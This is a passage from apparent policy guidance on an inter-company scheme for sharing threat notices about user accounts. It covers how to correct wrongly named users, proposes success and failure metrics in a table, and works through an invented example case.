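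If a company wrongly names someone, a person who wasn't involved in the original report should decide the case, ideally within a week. If the company made a mistake, it should restore the account, refund any lost subscription time and ask every recipient to confirm what it has undone. Members could also pay for an outside reviewer to settle disputed cases, since otherwise the user has to persuade the company that made the accusation.

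### Signs of success and failure

The JCDC playbook is more useful for deciding what to send than for judging results. Members can use its checklists to measure how complete their notices are, but they have to set their own targets for most other things. The following figures are suggestions to adjust after the first year:

| Measure | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent notices acknowledged within an hour | At least 95% | Less than 80% |
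| Notices that lead a recipient to change something | At least a quarter | Fewer than one in 20 |
| Named accounts that prove innocent | Less than 5% | More than 10% |
| Corrections that reach every recipient within one working day | All | Any that take more than a week |
| Identifiers deleted on time, with written confirmation | All | Any recipient that can't say what it still holds |
| Share of useful notices from the largest sender | Less than half | More than three-quarters |

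The table omits the number of notices because members can increase it by sending weaker warnings. The share of named accounts that prove innocent matters most to users, but it is also the easiest measure to underestimate, because the company learns of some mistakes only if someone appeals. Auditors should therefore re-examine a random sample of the cases that nobody has appealed.

In the invented case, one of the five named users (20%) was innocent, but five cases are too few to establish an error rate. Members should investigate each mistake from the start and apply the 10% limit once they have shared a few dozen accounts. If the error rate then exceeds the limit, they should stop sending identifiers until they find the cause, but continue to send notices without personal data.
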